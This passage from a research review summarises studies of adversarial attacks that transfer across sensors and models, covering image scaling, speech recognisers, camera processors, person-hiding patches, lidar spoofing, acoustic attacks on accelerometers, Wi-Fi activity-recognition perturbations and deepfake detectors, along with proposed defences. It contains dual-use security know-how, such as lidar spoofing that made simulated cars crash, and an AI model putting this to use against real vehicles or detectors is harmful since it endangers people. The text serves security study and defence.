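A shared processing step is a better target than the model when a small part of the input determines what the model receives and the attacker can find out the step's settings. Image scaling can meet both conditions. A developer can remove the weakness by switching to area averaging, and making that change in a widely used scaling library protects every model that uses it. Area averaging does not stop ordinary adversarial examples, which exploit the model itself.

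The weakness that the Kenansville study found is harder to repair in one place. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues note that engineers took decades to develop the standard speech features, and that replacing them could make recognisers less accurate without making them secure. If the fault lies in what the models have learned, developers would have to correct it in training. When the Kenansville researchers added altered recordings to the training data, the model became only slightly more robust and considerably less accurate.

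Attacks computed on a public speech model can also transfer to recognisers fine-tuned from it. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) computed untargeted attacks on four public models and tested the altered audio on versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attacker never queried the fine-tuned versions, and the speech had at least 500 times the power of the perturbation. The average word error rate rose from 16.4 to 92.6 percent. The source and target shared their processing, architecture and original weights, so the result does not show how much each of these contributed to the transfer.

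Nafez and colleagues then included attacks on the public model in the fine-tuning and added a penalty that kept the model's internal representation of altered speech close to that of clean speech. This cut the error rate under attack to 27.8 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for standard adversarial training. On clean speech, the error rate was 18.9 percent, 2.5 points higher than without a defence.

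An attacker who knew the method could apply it to the same public model with other recordings and use the result as a surrogate. In tests on three of the models in Polish and Portuguese, this raised the defended recognisers' error rates to between 37 and 49 percent. Developers also have to repeat the training for each version they fine-tune, whereas they can correct a scaling routine without knowing the attacker's source model.

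## Cameras, lidar and motion sensors of the same type

Sah and Ghasemzadeh never changed only the sensing device, but other researchers have done so with cameras, lidar (which measures distance using laser pulses) and accelerometer chips in phones and fitness trackers. Some of their attacks exploit what a model has learned, while others exploit a sensor fault that corrupts the readings regardless of which model receives them.

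### Why two sensors give different readings

An accelerometer chip contains a tiny mass on springs. When the chip accelerates, the mass lags behind, and the chip measures how far the mass has moved. For a mass m, a spring stiffness k and a displacement d, the size of the acceleration is kd/m. An amplifier strengthens the resulting signal, a low-pass filter smooths it, and a converter samples it at intervals and turns each sample into a number.

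Two chips can differ at every stage of measurement. Stiffer springs make a chip less sensitive, and filters with different cut-offs let through different vibrations. Converters also vary in timing and resolution. Suppose two chips each divide their range into 256 steps, but one covers −2 to 2 g and the other −16 to 16 g. Each step is then about 0.016 g on the first chip and 0.125 g on the second, so a disturbance of 0.05 g would show up on the first but often be lost to rounding on the second.

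In most colour cameras, each pixel of the raw image records only one colour. The camera's image processor fills in the missing colours (demosaicing), reduces noise and adjusts colour and contrast, usually by methods the manufacturer keeps secret. A lidar measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return, so an error of ten billionths of a second moves a point by 1.5 metres. Lidars differ in wavelength, scanning pattern and pulse timing.

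### One classifier behind four image processors

In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) computed perturbations that fool a classifier when its images come from one image processor but not when they come from others. They displayed 1,000 photographs on a monitor, captured them with a single camera and added the perturbations digitally to the raw images. They then ran each raw image separately through four processors: two commercial chips (the ARM Mali-C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2) and two simple programs, one that only demosaiced the image and one that also smoothed it.

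The attack needs a gradient computed through the processor, which the commercial chips do not provide, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate each chip. The first networks produced images that looked right, but their gradients were often too inaccurate for the attack. Retraining them on perturbed versions of the images under attack solved this. Evidently, two processors can produce similar outputs from ordinary images and still respond differently to perturbations.

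To spare the other processors, the attack minimises a sum of losses:

L(chosen processor, wanted label) + Σ L(other processor, original prediction)

As in Nakkiran's attack, the first term favours the attacker's chosen label for one system, and the remaining terms keep the other systems' predictions unchanged. Without the remaining terms, this is an ordinary attack, which shows how well perturbations transfer when nothing is done to prevent it.

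| Processor attacked | Success, ordinary attack | Transfer to the other three | Success, sparing attack | Transfer to the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28 to 40% | 92.2% | 0 to 4.3% |
| ARM Mali-C71 | 94.4% | 15 to 34% | 93.8% | 0 to 4.8% |
| Demosaicing and smoothing | 97.3% | 19 to 94% | 97.3% | 0 to 4.7% |
| Demosaicing only | 98.2% | 23 to 40% | 98.2% | 0 to 4.8% |

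An attack succeeded only if it produced one particular label, but any wrong label counted as transfer. Even by this easier standard, only one of the twelve ordinary transfers had a rate above 41 percent.

The gradient formula explains how this can happen when the classifier stays the same. Let g be the classifier's gradient with respect to the finished image, and let J be the matrix of how much each finished pixel changes with each raw value. The gradient with respect to the raw image is Jᵀg, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Two processors have different matrices, so the same classifier's gradient with respect to the raw image differs between them.

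For example, suppose a classifier's gradient with respect to its two neighbouring input pixels is (3, −1). If one processor leaves the raw pixels unchanged, the gradient with respect to the raw pixels is also (3, −1). If another replaces both pixels with their average, that gradient becomes (1, 1). A perturbation of length 1 along (3, −1) raises the loss by 3.16 with the first processor but only 0.63 with the second, because averaging cancels most of it. A perturbation of the same length along (1, 1) raises the loss by 1.41 with both.

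This may be why transfer between the two simple programs was so lopsided. Perturbations computed with smoothing worked 94 percent of the time when the target had no smoothing, but those computed without smoothing worked only 40 percent of the time on the target that used it. An attacker who doesn't know whether a camera smooths its images would do better to assume that it does.

Nakkiran's attack distinguished between separately trained models, whereas Phan and colleagues used a single classifier, so even sharing the whole model does not guarantee transfer. However, their attacker had to know or imitate every image processor involved. All the raw images also came from the same camera, so the experiment varied only the processing.

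In another experiment, the researchers kept the processor fixed and changed the lens. This time they added the perturbation to the picture on the monitor, so it passed through the lens. The attack succeeded about 90 percent of the time with the targeted lens and transferred to the other less than 10 percent of the time. The perturbations had distinctive patterns of fine and coarse detail, which the researchers attributed to differences in how much of each the two lenses let through.

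### A printed patch in front of six cameras

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to design a single attack that works on many cameras. They used printed patches that hide a person from a detector, a model that finds people in images. The attacker knew the detector but not the camera.

Their method includes a simulated image processor with six adjustable settings. Training alternates between changing the patch to hide people better and changing the settings to make them visible again, so the patch has to work under the least favourable processing. The researchers photographed each patch 20 times with each camera:

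| Success rate (%) | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch, a design from 2019 | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| New patch, no simulated processor | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 |
| New patch, settings not adjusted against it | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 |
| New patch, full method | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 |

With 20 photographs per camera, a single image can account for a difference of 5 points, so the smaller gaps between cameras mean little. The gain from the full method is much larger. Simulating a processor did not help by itself, with an average of 68 percent compared with 70 percent without it. The average rose to 96 percent only when the settings worked against the patch. An attacker who doesn't know the camera can therefore compensate by preparing for a range of cameras.

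In Wei and colleagues' tests on digital images, simulated camera processing did not weaken their patch, although they describe such processing as a natural defence. The patch hid 57 to 74 percent of people under four simulated processor settings, compared with 54 percent in the original images. A patch of random noise also hid slightly more people after processing (9 to 15 percent, against 7), so part of the increase probably comes from the detector doing worse on processed images in general.

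### Nine lidars

A neural network on a self-driving car detects vehicles and pedestrians in the point cloud that the car's lidar records. In a spoofing attack, an attacker fires laser pulses at the lidar to make it record false distances. The false points may form a car that isn't there, or the attack may scatter the points of a real car so that the network fails to detect it.

Most earlier studies had tested spoofing on one model, Velodyne's VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied nine lidars from seven companies and reported how many points they could add to or remove from seven of them:

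| Lidar | Obstacle to a chosen shape | False points added | Real points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Two lasers fire at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | About 19,200 |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | About 206,000 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 28 |
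| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 113 |

Earlier attacks that added objects assumed the attacker could arrange the false points in a chosen shape. This requires predicting when the lidar will fire in each direction, because the arrival time of a false pulse determines the distance the lidar records. Attackers could control the shape only on the VLP-16. They could not do so even on the VLP-32c, from the same company, because its false points always appeared in pairs at equal distances.

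Newer lidars prevent the prediction in two ways. Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses. Pulse fingerprinting sends pulses in a recognisable pattern, apparently pairs with a particular gap, and rejects returns that don't match. Manufacturers introduced these features mainly to stop nearby lidars from interfering with one another.

Removing points is easier, because the attacker doesn't need to control where they end up. Sato and colleagues flooded the sensors with pulses without trying to match the sensors' timing. This worked on both older lidars and on three of the five newer ones. In a driving simulator, the car hit a stationary vehicle in all ten runs with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios if the attack began early enough, but never with the XT32, the lidar with fingerprinting.

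The researchers had no laser to match the OS1-32's unusual wavelength, so its low numbers do not show that its design is secure. The XT32's protection depended on what the attacker knew. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses partial knowledge of when a lidar scans each direction. It removed more than 96 percent of the points in the attacked area on each of three commercial lidars, even with fingerprinting. An attacker who owns a lidar of the same model may be able to learn the scanning pattern without touching the target.

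### What the detector learned from its data

The 2023 study also measured how much the detector's training matters. The researchers simulated a false car at 15 distances and displaced its points by the errors that timing randomisation causes. They then tested five copies of one detector design, PointPillars, each trained on different data:

| Training data | False car detected, no randomisation | Average with randomisation |
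|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The same sensor feature therefore protected some detectors well and others hardly at all. The detectors trained on nuScenes and Lyft could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which made them easy to fool with false points but harder to hide a real car from. The Waymo and Apollo versions had the opposite strengths.

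Fingerprinting weakened removal attacks much more than attacks that add objects, for a similar reason. At the strength measured on the XT32, it lets about 100 of the attacker's points through. In the simulations, it reduced the success of added objects by only 3 percent on average, because 100 points were usually enough to be detected as a car. It reduced the success of removal by 63 percent, because a car that loses 100 points usually has enough left to be detected.

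### Sound and accelerometer chips

Sound can push the mass inside an accelerometer, as movement does. The effect is normally negligible, but a tone at the natural frequency of the mass and its springs can build up a large vibration. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) tested two units each of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers by playing them a range of tones while they lay still.

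Seventeen of the 20 models were affected. Fifteen gave readings that fluctuated as if the chip were shaking, 13 gave readings with a constant offset, as if it were accelerating steadily, and 11 did both. The three unaffected models were all automotive chips from Murata. Most of the resistant chips were larger, which suggests that the size of the moving parts matters.

Fluctuating readings occur when the low-pass filter lets some of the vibration through and the converter samples it too slowly, which makes a fast oscillation appear as a slower one. A constant offset occurs when the vibration exceeds the amplifier's range. The amplifier then cuts off the peaks unevenly, which shifts the signal's average away from its true value, and a later low-pass filter can't remove that shift.

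Both errors can affect a finished product. The researchers used sound alone to make a motionless Fitbit count 2,100 steps in about 40 minutes. In another test, a phone's tilt steered a toy car, and an audio file played through the phone's own speaker disturbed its accelerometer enough to drive the car.

Trippel and colleagues recommended that new chips have better low-pass filters, and either an amplifier that tolerates larger signals or another filter before the amplifier. Stiffer springs would raise the natural frequency, making the vibration easier to filter out, but would also reduce the chip's sensitivity. Sound-absorbing foam also helps, but small devices lack room for it.

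For devices already in use, they proposed two changes to the software. One takes two readings half an oscillation apart and averages them. If the true acceleration is a and the vibration adds n to the first reading, it subtracts about n from the second:

½ [(a + n) + (a − n)] = a

The other change adds a random delay before each reading and averages several readings. Like timing randomisation in lidar, this stops the attacker from relying on the sensor's schedule. Neither change can correct the constant offset from an overloaded amplifier, and both require software that controls when the converter samples.

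### Learned weaknesses and hardware weaknesses

The accelerometer attack needs no machine-learning model. It corrupts the sensor's readings, which causes errors in any program that relies on them, whether a neural network or a simple step counter. An attacker can reuse it on every product with a vulnerable chip because it exploits a hardware weakness. This differs from the transfer of an adversarial example, which also depends on what the target model has learned.

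Attacks through a camera's image processor and attacks on an accelerometer can both require the source and target to use the same type of device. The perturbations made for one image processor exploited the classifier's learned response, but usually only that processor passed them to the classifier in the right form. Replacing the classifier could stop such an attack. An attack on a vulnerable accelerometer makes the readings themselves false, so new software would not correct them, although a well-designed program might detect the problem.

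Lidar spoofing can exploit weaknesses in both the detector and the sensor. Earlier attackers could add at most about 200 points, whereas a real car just ahead produces about 2,000, so they needed a detector that had learned to accept a sparse or misplaced pattern as a car. With more than 6,000 points on the VLP-16, an attacker can reproduce the full shape of a car. A detector that reports this car is responding correctly to false data, so retraining it on adversarial examples is unlikely to help.

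For Sah and Ghasemzadeh's claim, this means that an attack's success on two devices with the same sensor is not enough to show that the devices' models share knowledge. Researchers can check where the error arises by looking at the readings before they reach the model. The error comes from the hardware if the sensor reports movement while it lies still, and from the model if the readings accurately record a small change in the scene but the label is wrong.

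### How far a result from one device extends

The two accelerometers of each model behaved identically. Two units per model is a small sample, but an attacker could reasonably practise on one chip and expect similar behaviour from another of the same model.

The product around the chip can still change the size of the effect. The largest false reading from one chip was 1.9 g on its own and 2 g inside a Samsung Galaxy S5, but 0.4 g inside a Galaxy Note 3. The manufacturer predicts the effect less reliably than the model number does. The largest false readings from six Analog Devices chips ranged from 0.8 to 7.9 g, and an attacker could choose a shape on only one of the two Velodyne lidars.

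A test on a single device supports only a narrow conclusion. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) describes adversarial patches shown on a phone screen to one commercial face-recognition camera. Because the camera reports only an identity and a confidence score, a successful attack does not establish whether the patch would work on another camera with the same recognition model, or on the same camera with another model. Separating the effect of the camera from that of the model would require at least two cameras and two models, tested in every combination.

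The 2023 study covered nine lidars, but none that work at a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres and none of the proprietary designs in Waymo's robotaxis. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that electromagnetic interference can also disturb a lidar's receiving circuit, its monitoring sensors and the parts that steer its beam. Timing randomisation and fingerprinting check the returning light, so they may offer no protection against faults elsewhere in the device.

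*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that jamming a lidar by flooding it with pulses leaves nearly random points, with too little structure to recover the scene from the point cloud alone. It proposes using the full returning light signal instead, which a lidar normally reduces to a few distances.

Another defence is to compare the lidar's readings with those of a different type of sensor. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes a spoofing attack that makes a vehicle misjudge its position, and a defence that detects the attack by estimating the vehicle's movement from its motion sensors. Laser pulses do not affect those sensors, so an attacker would have to disturb them separately, perhaps with sound, and make the two sets of false readings agree.

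## Wi-Fi activity recognition with unknown sampling and timing

In most of the earlier cases, the attacker knew the form of the target's input, such as the length of a tracker's window. When the target is a hidden device that recognises people's activities from Wi-Fi signals, the attacker may not know its window length or sampling rate. The attacker here is defending privacy by having a router disturb those signals.

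### How a radio channel reveals movement

A Wi-Fi signal reaches a receiver along many paths, both directly and by reflecting off walls, furniture and people. The copies strengthen or weaken one another depending on their delays. At 5 GHz, the wavelength is about 6 cm, so lengthening a reflected path by 3 cm can make copies that reinforced each other cancel instead. *Et Tu Alexa?* (2018) notes that nearby receivers can observe the changes a moving person causes, often from outside the building, because ordinary walls don't block Wi-Fi.

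Wi-Fi splits each channel into narrow frequency bands called subcarriers. To decode data, the receiver must know how the channel alters the signal on each one, so every packet begins with a preamble that both devices know in advance. If the router sends a preamble value x and the channel multiplies it by h, the receiver gets y = hx plus some noise. It then estimates the channel as:

ĥ = y / x

These estimates are called channel state information (CSI). An activity classifier takes a series of them as input.

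A router can falsify the estimate because the receiver assumes the preamble value x is standard. Suppose the channel h is 0.8 and the standard x is 1. If the router sends 1.25 instead, the receiver gets 1 and estimates the channel as 1 rather than 0.8. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation*, confirmed this with radio equipment. Tripling the preamble value on one subcarrier raised the estimated channel strength from 1.19 to 3.59. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Protection in WiFi Sensing via CSI Fuzzing*, proposed altering the same values to protect privacy.

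The receiver needs the same estimate to decode the rest of the packet, which the router does not alter. A perturbation that is too strong therefore disrupts the Wi-Fi connection as well as the activity recogniser.

### What earlier attacks had to know

Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition*, compared earlier attacks by whether they required knowing the target's model, input window, activity duration and sampling rate. By their account, four attacks that directly altered the classifier's input required all of this information and access to the device. IS-WARS, which worked by radio, also required all of the information, and the attack by Li and colleagues required all of it except the model.

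This comparison may be unfair to WiCAM, one of the four attacks that altered the input directly. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes it as a black-box attack that computes its perturbations on a stand-in network.

Li and colleagues' attacks on unknown models succeeded more often when the target closely resembled the source model. Their targeted attacks worked about 98 percent of the time when they knew the model. When the target had the same architecture but had learned from different people, success fell to 66 percent. It was 49 percent on a convolutional network with one fewer layer, 27 percent on a recurrent network (LSTM) and 20 percent on a transformer, where the success rate expected by chance was 18 percent.

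The result for different people contrasts with the result for activity trackers, where targeted attacks between groups of wearers failed. Li and colleagues designed each perturbation to work on many recordings, which may have made it less dependent on how any one person moves. But their test used only eight people for the source and two for the target.

An attacker with a separate transmitter doesn't know exactly when the perturbation will meet the router's signal. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems*, added random phase shifts while designing the perturbation so that it would work at any delay. Compared with ignoring the delay, allowing for it changed the accuracy of four kinds of sensing system by about 35 to 60 percent. Attacks on images can use a similar method, averaging over random transformations.

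An attacker who has the router alter its own preamble avoids this problem, because the perturbation is part of the packet. But the attacker still doesn't know when the target's window begins or how many packets it includes. A two-second window holds 1,000 readings at 500 Hz and 200 at 100 Hz, so a perturbation made for one cannot be added directly to the other.

### A perturbation that does not depend on the window

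GRAW, a system by Kim and colleagues, starts with a source model trained on labelled recordings of the activities GRAW is meant to hide. The source model is a Bi-LSTM, a network that reads a sequence in both directions and accepts sequences of any length. The researchers downsampled the recordings, originally taken at 100 to 1,000 readings a second, to 40 or 50. Human movement shifts the frequency of a Wi-Fi signal by at most about 30 Hz, and usually by much less, so a target model that samples faster probably relies on the same slow changes. The source model's accuracy dropped only when the rate fell below 10 readings a second.

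The researchers then used the source model's input gradient to compute a reference perturbation for each recording. Computing it requires the whole recording, but a router has to act before the person has finished moving.

Gong, Li and colleagues addressed a similar problem for spoken commands in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They trained a network to imitate an attack that had access to the whole recording. The network used only the part already spoken to determine when to play five short bursts of noise. It changed the recogniser's answer up to 43.5 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the attack it imitated, and clearly did better than random noise.

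GRAW's generator uses only the five most recent channel estimates, which cover a tenth of a second at 50 Hz. The router gets these estimates from packets it receives. This works because a radio channel is the same in both directions if the two devices exchange packets within about 20 milliseconds at 5 GHz.

The simplest way to train such a generator is behavioural cloning, which fits its output to each reference perturbation separately. Kim and colleagues instead used generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the generator's perturbations from the references. Without a term that encourages varied output, the objective is:

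min over generator, max over discriminator: E_generator[log D(s, a)] + E_reference[log(1 − D(s, a))]

Here s is the recent channel estimates, a is the perturbation, and D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the pair came from the generator. E is the average over pairs of the named kind. The discriminator is trained to raise the total by telling the two kinds apart, and the generator is trained to lower it by making them hard to distinguish. Kim and colleagues chose this method because they expected it to work better in unfamiliar surroundings.

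One preamble affects all the receiver's antennas, so the router often can't produce the generator's exact change, and GRAW uses the closest one available. Suppose the channels to two antennas are (1, 0.5) and the wanted changes are (0.2, −0.1). With a standard preamble value of 1, the best single adjustment is 0.12, which produces changes of (0.12, 0.06), so the second antenna's estimate moves in the wrong direction. In tests, this restriction raised the power GRAW needed by less than 2 dB compared with a hypothetical router that could send each antenna its own preamble.

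The short memory also spreads the perturbation fairly evenly over time. An attack that sees the whole recording can concentrate its power on the moments that most affect the source model's output, but the target's window may miss those moments. For example, if 80 percent of a four-second perturbation's energy falls in the first second, a target that analyses only the last two seconds receives at most 20 percent of the energy, compared with 50 percent if the perturbation is even. GRAW gives up some efficiency on a known window so that it works more reliably when the window is unknown.

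### Seven target models

Kim and colleagues used two public datasets and one of their own, recorded in five environments in total. Each has five or six activities.

| Target model | Input | Window | Listed sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, as in the source | Channel estimates | Variable | 40 or 50 Hz |
| LSTM | Channel estimates | 2 s | 500 Hz |
| LSTM with attention | Channel estimates | 2 s | 500 Hz |
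| Convolutional network with LSTM | Channel estimates | 1.6 s | 1,000 Hz |
| Random forest | Summary statistics | 1.6 s | 1,000 Hz |
| Convolutional network | Frequencies over time | Variable | 100 Hz |
| Transformer | Frequencies over time | 2 s | 100 Hz |

The two models listed at 1,000 Hz used a dataset recorded at 320 Hz. If the extra readings were interpolated, they added no information, so this is a weaker test of an unknown sampling rate than it appears from the table.

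GRAW was the only radio attack that reduced all seven models to the accuracy of random guessing. On the model that matched the source, it did about as well as or better than the other radio attacks, even though some of them used information about the target that GRAW did not. On the other models, its success was the highest or close to it at every attack strength. A fixed perturbation for each activity sometimes matched GRAW but did badly on the transformer.

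In one dataset, the classifier labeled most of the perturbed recordings "turn". A classifier that always outputs "turn" is right a fifth of the time if the five activities are equally common, so chance-level accuracy doesn't mean the outputs are random. The perturbation may be pushing recordings into a default label, as may have happened with the chest tracker. That would be enough to protect privacy, but it would be weak evidence that the models have learned the same detailed features of each activity.

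The comparison attacks did not include random noise of the same strength. Testing such noise, spread as evenly over time as in GRAW, would show how much of the effect comes from the source model and how much from strong interference that reaches every window.

### A change of surroundings

One of the public datasets includes some recordings with a clear line of sight between transmitter and receiver, and others with an obstruction. When the source model was trained on unobstructed recordings and the target model on obstructed ones, GRAW needed about as much power as a gradient attack with access to each whole recording.

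In the opposite direction, GRAW removed 75 percent of the target's accuracy at −3 dB, while behavioural cloning needed 3 dB, twice the amplitude, to do the same. Both methods imitated the same kind of reference perturbation, so the training method made a large difference to how well the attack worked in new surroundings. However, the activities and equipment did not change, and this was the only dataset that allowed such a test.

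### Protecting privacy without losing the connection

Kim and colleagues also ran GRAW live on programmable radios with two antennas each. Computing a perturbation took 0.6 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds between updates. At −4 dB, GRAW cut the classifier's accuracy by more than half while 99.7 percent of packets arrived intact. At −3 dB, 96.3 percent did.

If a classifier that was right 90 percent of the time lost half its accuracy, it would still be right 45 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing among five activities. Reducing accuracy to the level of guessing required a perturbation strength of −2 dB. Packets still arrived reliably at that strength when all the antennas carried the same data, but sending the same data on every antenna is slower than sending different data on each.

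A legitimate device on the same network would also receive the altered preamble. Against one target, a −3 dB perturbation reduced accuracy on falls almost to zero, so a router hiding its owner's movements could also disable a fall alarm. Kim and colleagues suggest that users turn GRAW on only when they need it, and leave the problem of mixed devices to future work. Commercial routers don't let their owners control the preamble, so manufacturers would have to build the system in.

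GRAW lost more of its effect than behavioural cloning did when the target used a principal-component filter, which keeps only the patterns that vary most in ordinary recordings. The source had no such filter, and the target's filter may have removed some of GRAW's perturbation. An unknown processing step can therefore still weaken an attack designed for unknown windows. Against a target trained on adversarial examples, GRAW did better than both behavioural cloning and the attack by Li and colleagues.

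Cao and colleagues tested a different defence, meant for developers of legitimate systems. They trained sensing models to recognise perturbed signals as a separate class, and the models detected more than 97 percent of them. The perturbations used in training came from the same attack as those detected, so this result does not show that the models would recognise GRAW's.

### Much weaker transfer in another study

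*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (November 2025) reports much lower success for attacks transferred between five types of model trained on the same dataset. Of its two activity datasets, one comes from a controlled laboratory and the other from homes and offices with commercial devices.

| Size of perturbation relative to signal | Transfer, laboratory | Transfer, homes and offices | White-box, laboratory | White-box, homes and offices |
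|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 13.2% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| 32% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 58.9% | 59.2% |
| 56% | 14.5% | 22.1% | 64.8% | 69.4% |

The sizes are amplitude ratios corresponding to the study's signal-to-noise levels of 40, 20, 10 and 5 dB. By the usual conversion, GRAW's −4 dB is a ratio of about 63 percent, close to the bottom row, but the two studies measure the perturbation against different signals.

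GRAW measures its perturbation relative to the whole preamble, so its ratio also gives the relative change in the channel estimate. Most of that estimate may come from stationary walls and furniture. The 2025 study subtracts each subcarrier's average before adding the perturbation, which leaves mainly the variation. Suppose an estimate averages 10 and movement typically changes it by 1. A 63 percent perturbation of the whole estimate is 6.3, while a 56 percent perturbation of the variation is 0.56. GRAW's budget could therefore be about ten times larger in absolute terms, although a classifier that subtracts averages would remove any constant part of the perturbation.

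The studies also define success differently. If an attack reduces accuracy from 90 to 45 percent, Kim and colleagues would report a success rate of 50 percent, because the classifier has lost half its accuracy. For an untargeted attack, Li and colleagues would report 45 percent, the number of percentage points lost. The classifier's error rate would be 55 percent.

Targeted attacks on models that identify people transferred less than 2 percent of the time on average, even at the largest budget. The study concludes that identification is more resistant than activity recognition, but its attacks on activity recognition were untargeted. The difference could be explained by targeted attacks being harder.

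### Physical limits depend on who is attacking

The 2025 study also restricted some perturbations to changes that a real radio channel could plausibly produce. These perturbations had to vary smoothly over time and between neighbouring subcarriers, and to preserve the normal correlation between antennas. The restrictions reduced average transfer across the four budgets from 8.8 to 3.5 percent on the laboratory data and from 14.4 to 5.0 percent on the other dataset. The table averages the restricted and unrestricted attacks, so its figures understate what an unrestricted attacker could achieve.

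These limits describe an outside transmitter better than a router. Li and colleagues showed that a device controlling its own preamble can change one subcarrier without changing its neighbours. GRAW's main physical limits are that all the receiver's antennas share one preamble and that the connection must keep working. A router's owner may therefore be able to carry out an attack that would be unrealistic for a stranger with a transmitter.

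The study's results for fixed perturbations suggest that knowing the model helps an attacker more than seeing the recording. A single perturbation added to every recording succeeded about 45 percent of the time on both activity datasets at the 32 percent level. White-box attacks designed for each recording succeeded 59 percent of the time, while transferred ones succeeded only 8 to 13 percent of the time. This comparison assumes that the researchers tested each fixed perturbation on the model they computed it for, as their description suggests.

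### Does "zero knowledge" mean no overlap?

"Zero knowledge" in the title of the GRAW paper refers to what the attacker knows about the target, but the source and target models still had a lot in common in the experiments. Both learned the same activities from the same dataset, usually in the same rooms. Because the channel is the same in both directions, the router also had nearly the same live measurements as the device it was attacking. Both models also depended on the narrow range of frequencies that human movement produces.

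GRAW's results are therefore compatible with Sah and Ghasemzadeh's claim that transfer requires shared knowledge, but they count against a stronger reading of the advice to attackers, that someone must find out what two systems share before exploiting it. Kim and colleagues could rely on features that almost any Wi-Fi activity recogniser would have, and they made the perturbation less sensitive to features that vary. A harder test would train the source model on one dataset and attack a target trained on another, with different people, rooms and equipment.

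Cao and colleagues came closer to testing systems with little in common. They designed perturbations using models for gestures, breathing and identity, then attacked a system that located people indoors. Its accuracy fell by 78 percent, even though they had used neither its model nor its data to design the perturbations. They argue that one perturbation can affect such different systems because all of the systems derive their features from the strength and phase of the same radio channel.

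If that is the whole explanation, the models need not have learned anything in common. The attack would work by corrupting a measurement that every program depends on, much as sound can disturb an accelerometer. In a preliminary test, random perturbations distorted the systems' features less than optimised ones did, which suggests that the design of the perturbation also matters. Measuring the location system's accuracy under random perturbations of equal power would show how much the design matters.

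## Deepfake detectors compared one shared attribute at a time

In most of the experiments on trackers, speech and Wi-Fi, several attributes changed together, so nobody could measure how much each one contributed to transfer. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) addressed this by training deepfake detectors with every combination of three attributes. A deepfake detector classifies a picture of a face as real or manipulated.

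### Sixty detectors and two attacks

The researchers used three convolutional architectures and three transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They pretrained one version of each architecture on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and another on recognising faces. They trained each of these 12 networks separately on five sets of manipulated images. Four sets each contained one kind of manipulation (swapped faces, reenacted expressions, wholly generated faces or edited features), and the fifth combined all four. This produced 60 detectors, all trained on the same real photographs.

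Each detector served as a source against the 59 others, which gives 3,540 ordered pairs. For every source, the researchers perturbed 2,000 manipulated images so that the source would label them real, changing no pixel value by more than 8 levels out of 255. The success rate is the share of images that the target labelled correctly before the attack and labelled real afterwards.

They repeated this with two attacks. AutoAttack is a standard package, and the version used here combines two gradient methods with a random search. The other attack, a variant of Carlini–Wagner, looks for a perturbation δ that minimises:

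average over T of max(m(T(x + δ)) + 1, 0)

Here m is the detector's margin for "manipulated", in log-odds, and the detector labels the image real when m is negative. T is a small random rotation, shift and rescaling with some added noise. The 1 makes the attack continue after the label changes, so for a detector with a threshold of 0.5, the loss reaches zero only when the probability of "manipulated" falls below 0.27. Both attacks fooled their own source more than 99 percent of the time on average, so weak attacks cannot explain low transfer.

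### How much each attribute adds

To measure the effect of architecture, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of source and target models while holding the other attributes of each fixed. In one combination, the sources were pretrained on ImageNet and trained on swapped faces, while the targets were pretrained on face recognition and trained on reenacted expressions. There were six sources and six targets, one per architecture, which made 36 pairs. The researchers subtracted the average success rate of the 30 pairs with different architectures from that of the six pairs with the same architecture. They averaged this difference over 90 such combinations, then used the same method for the other attributes.

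| What source and target share | Gain with AutoAttack (points) | Gain with the margin attack (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Architecture family only | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |
| Manipulated training images | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |

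The gains are in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. "Architecture family only" means the two detectors had different designs but were both convolutional networks or both transformers. All eight gains are statistically significant, and leaving out any one architecture or training set did not change the main pattern.

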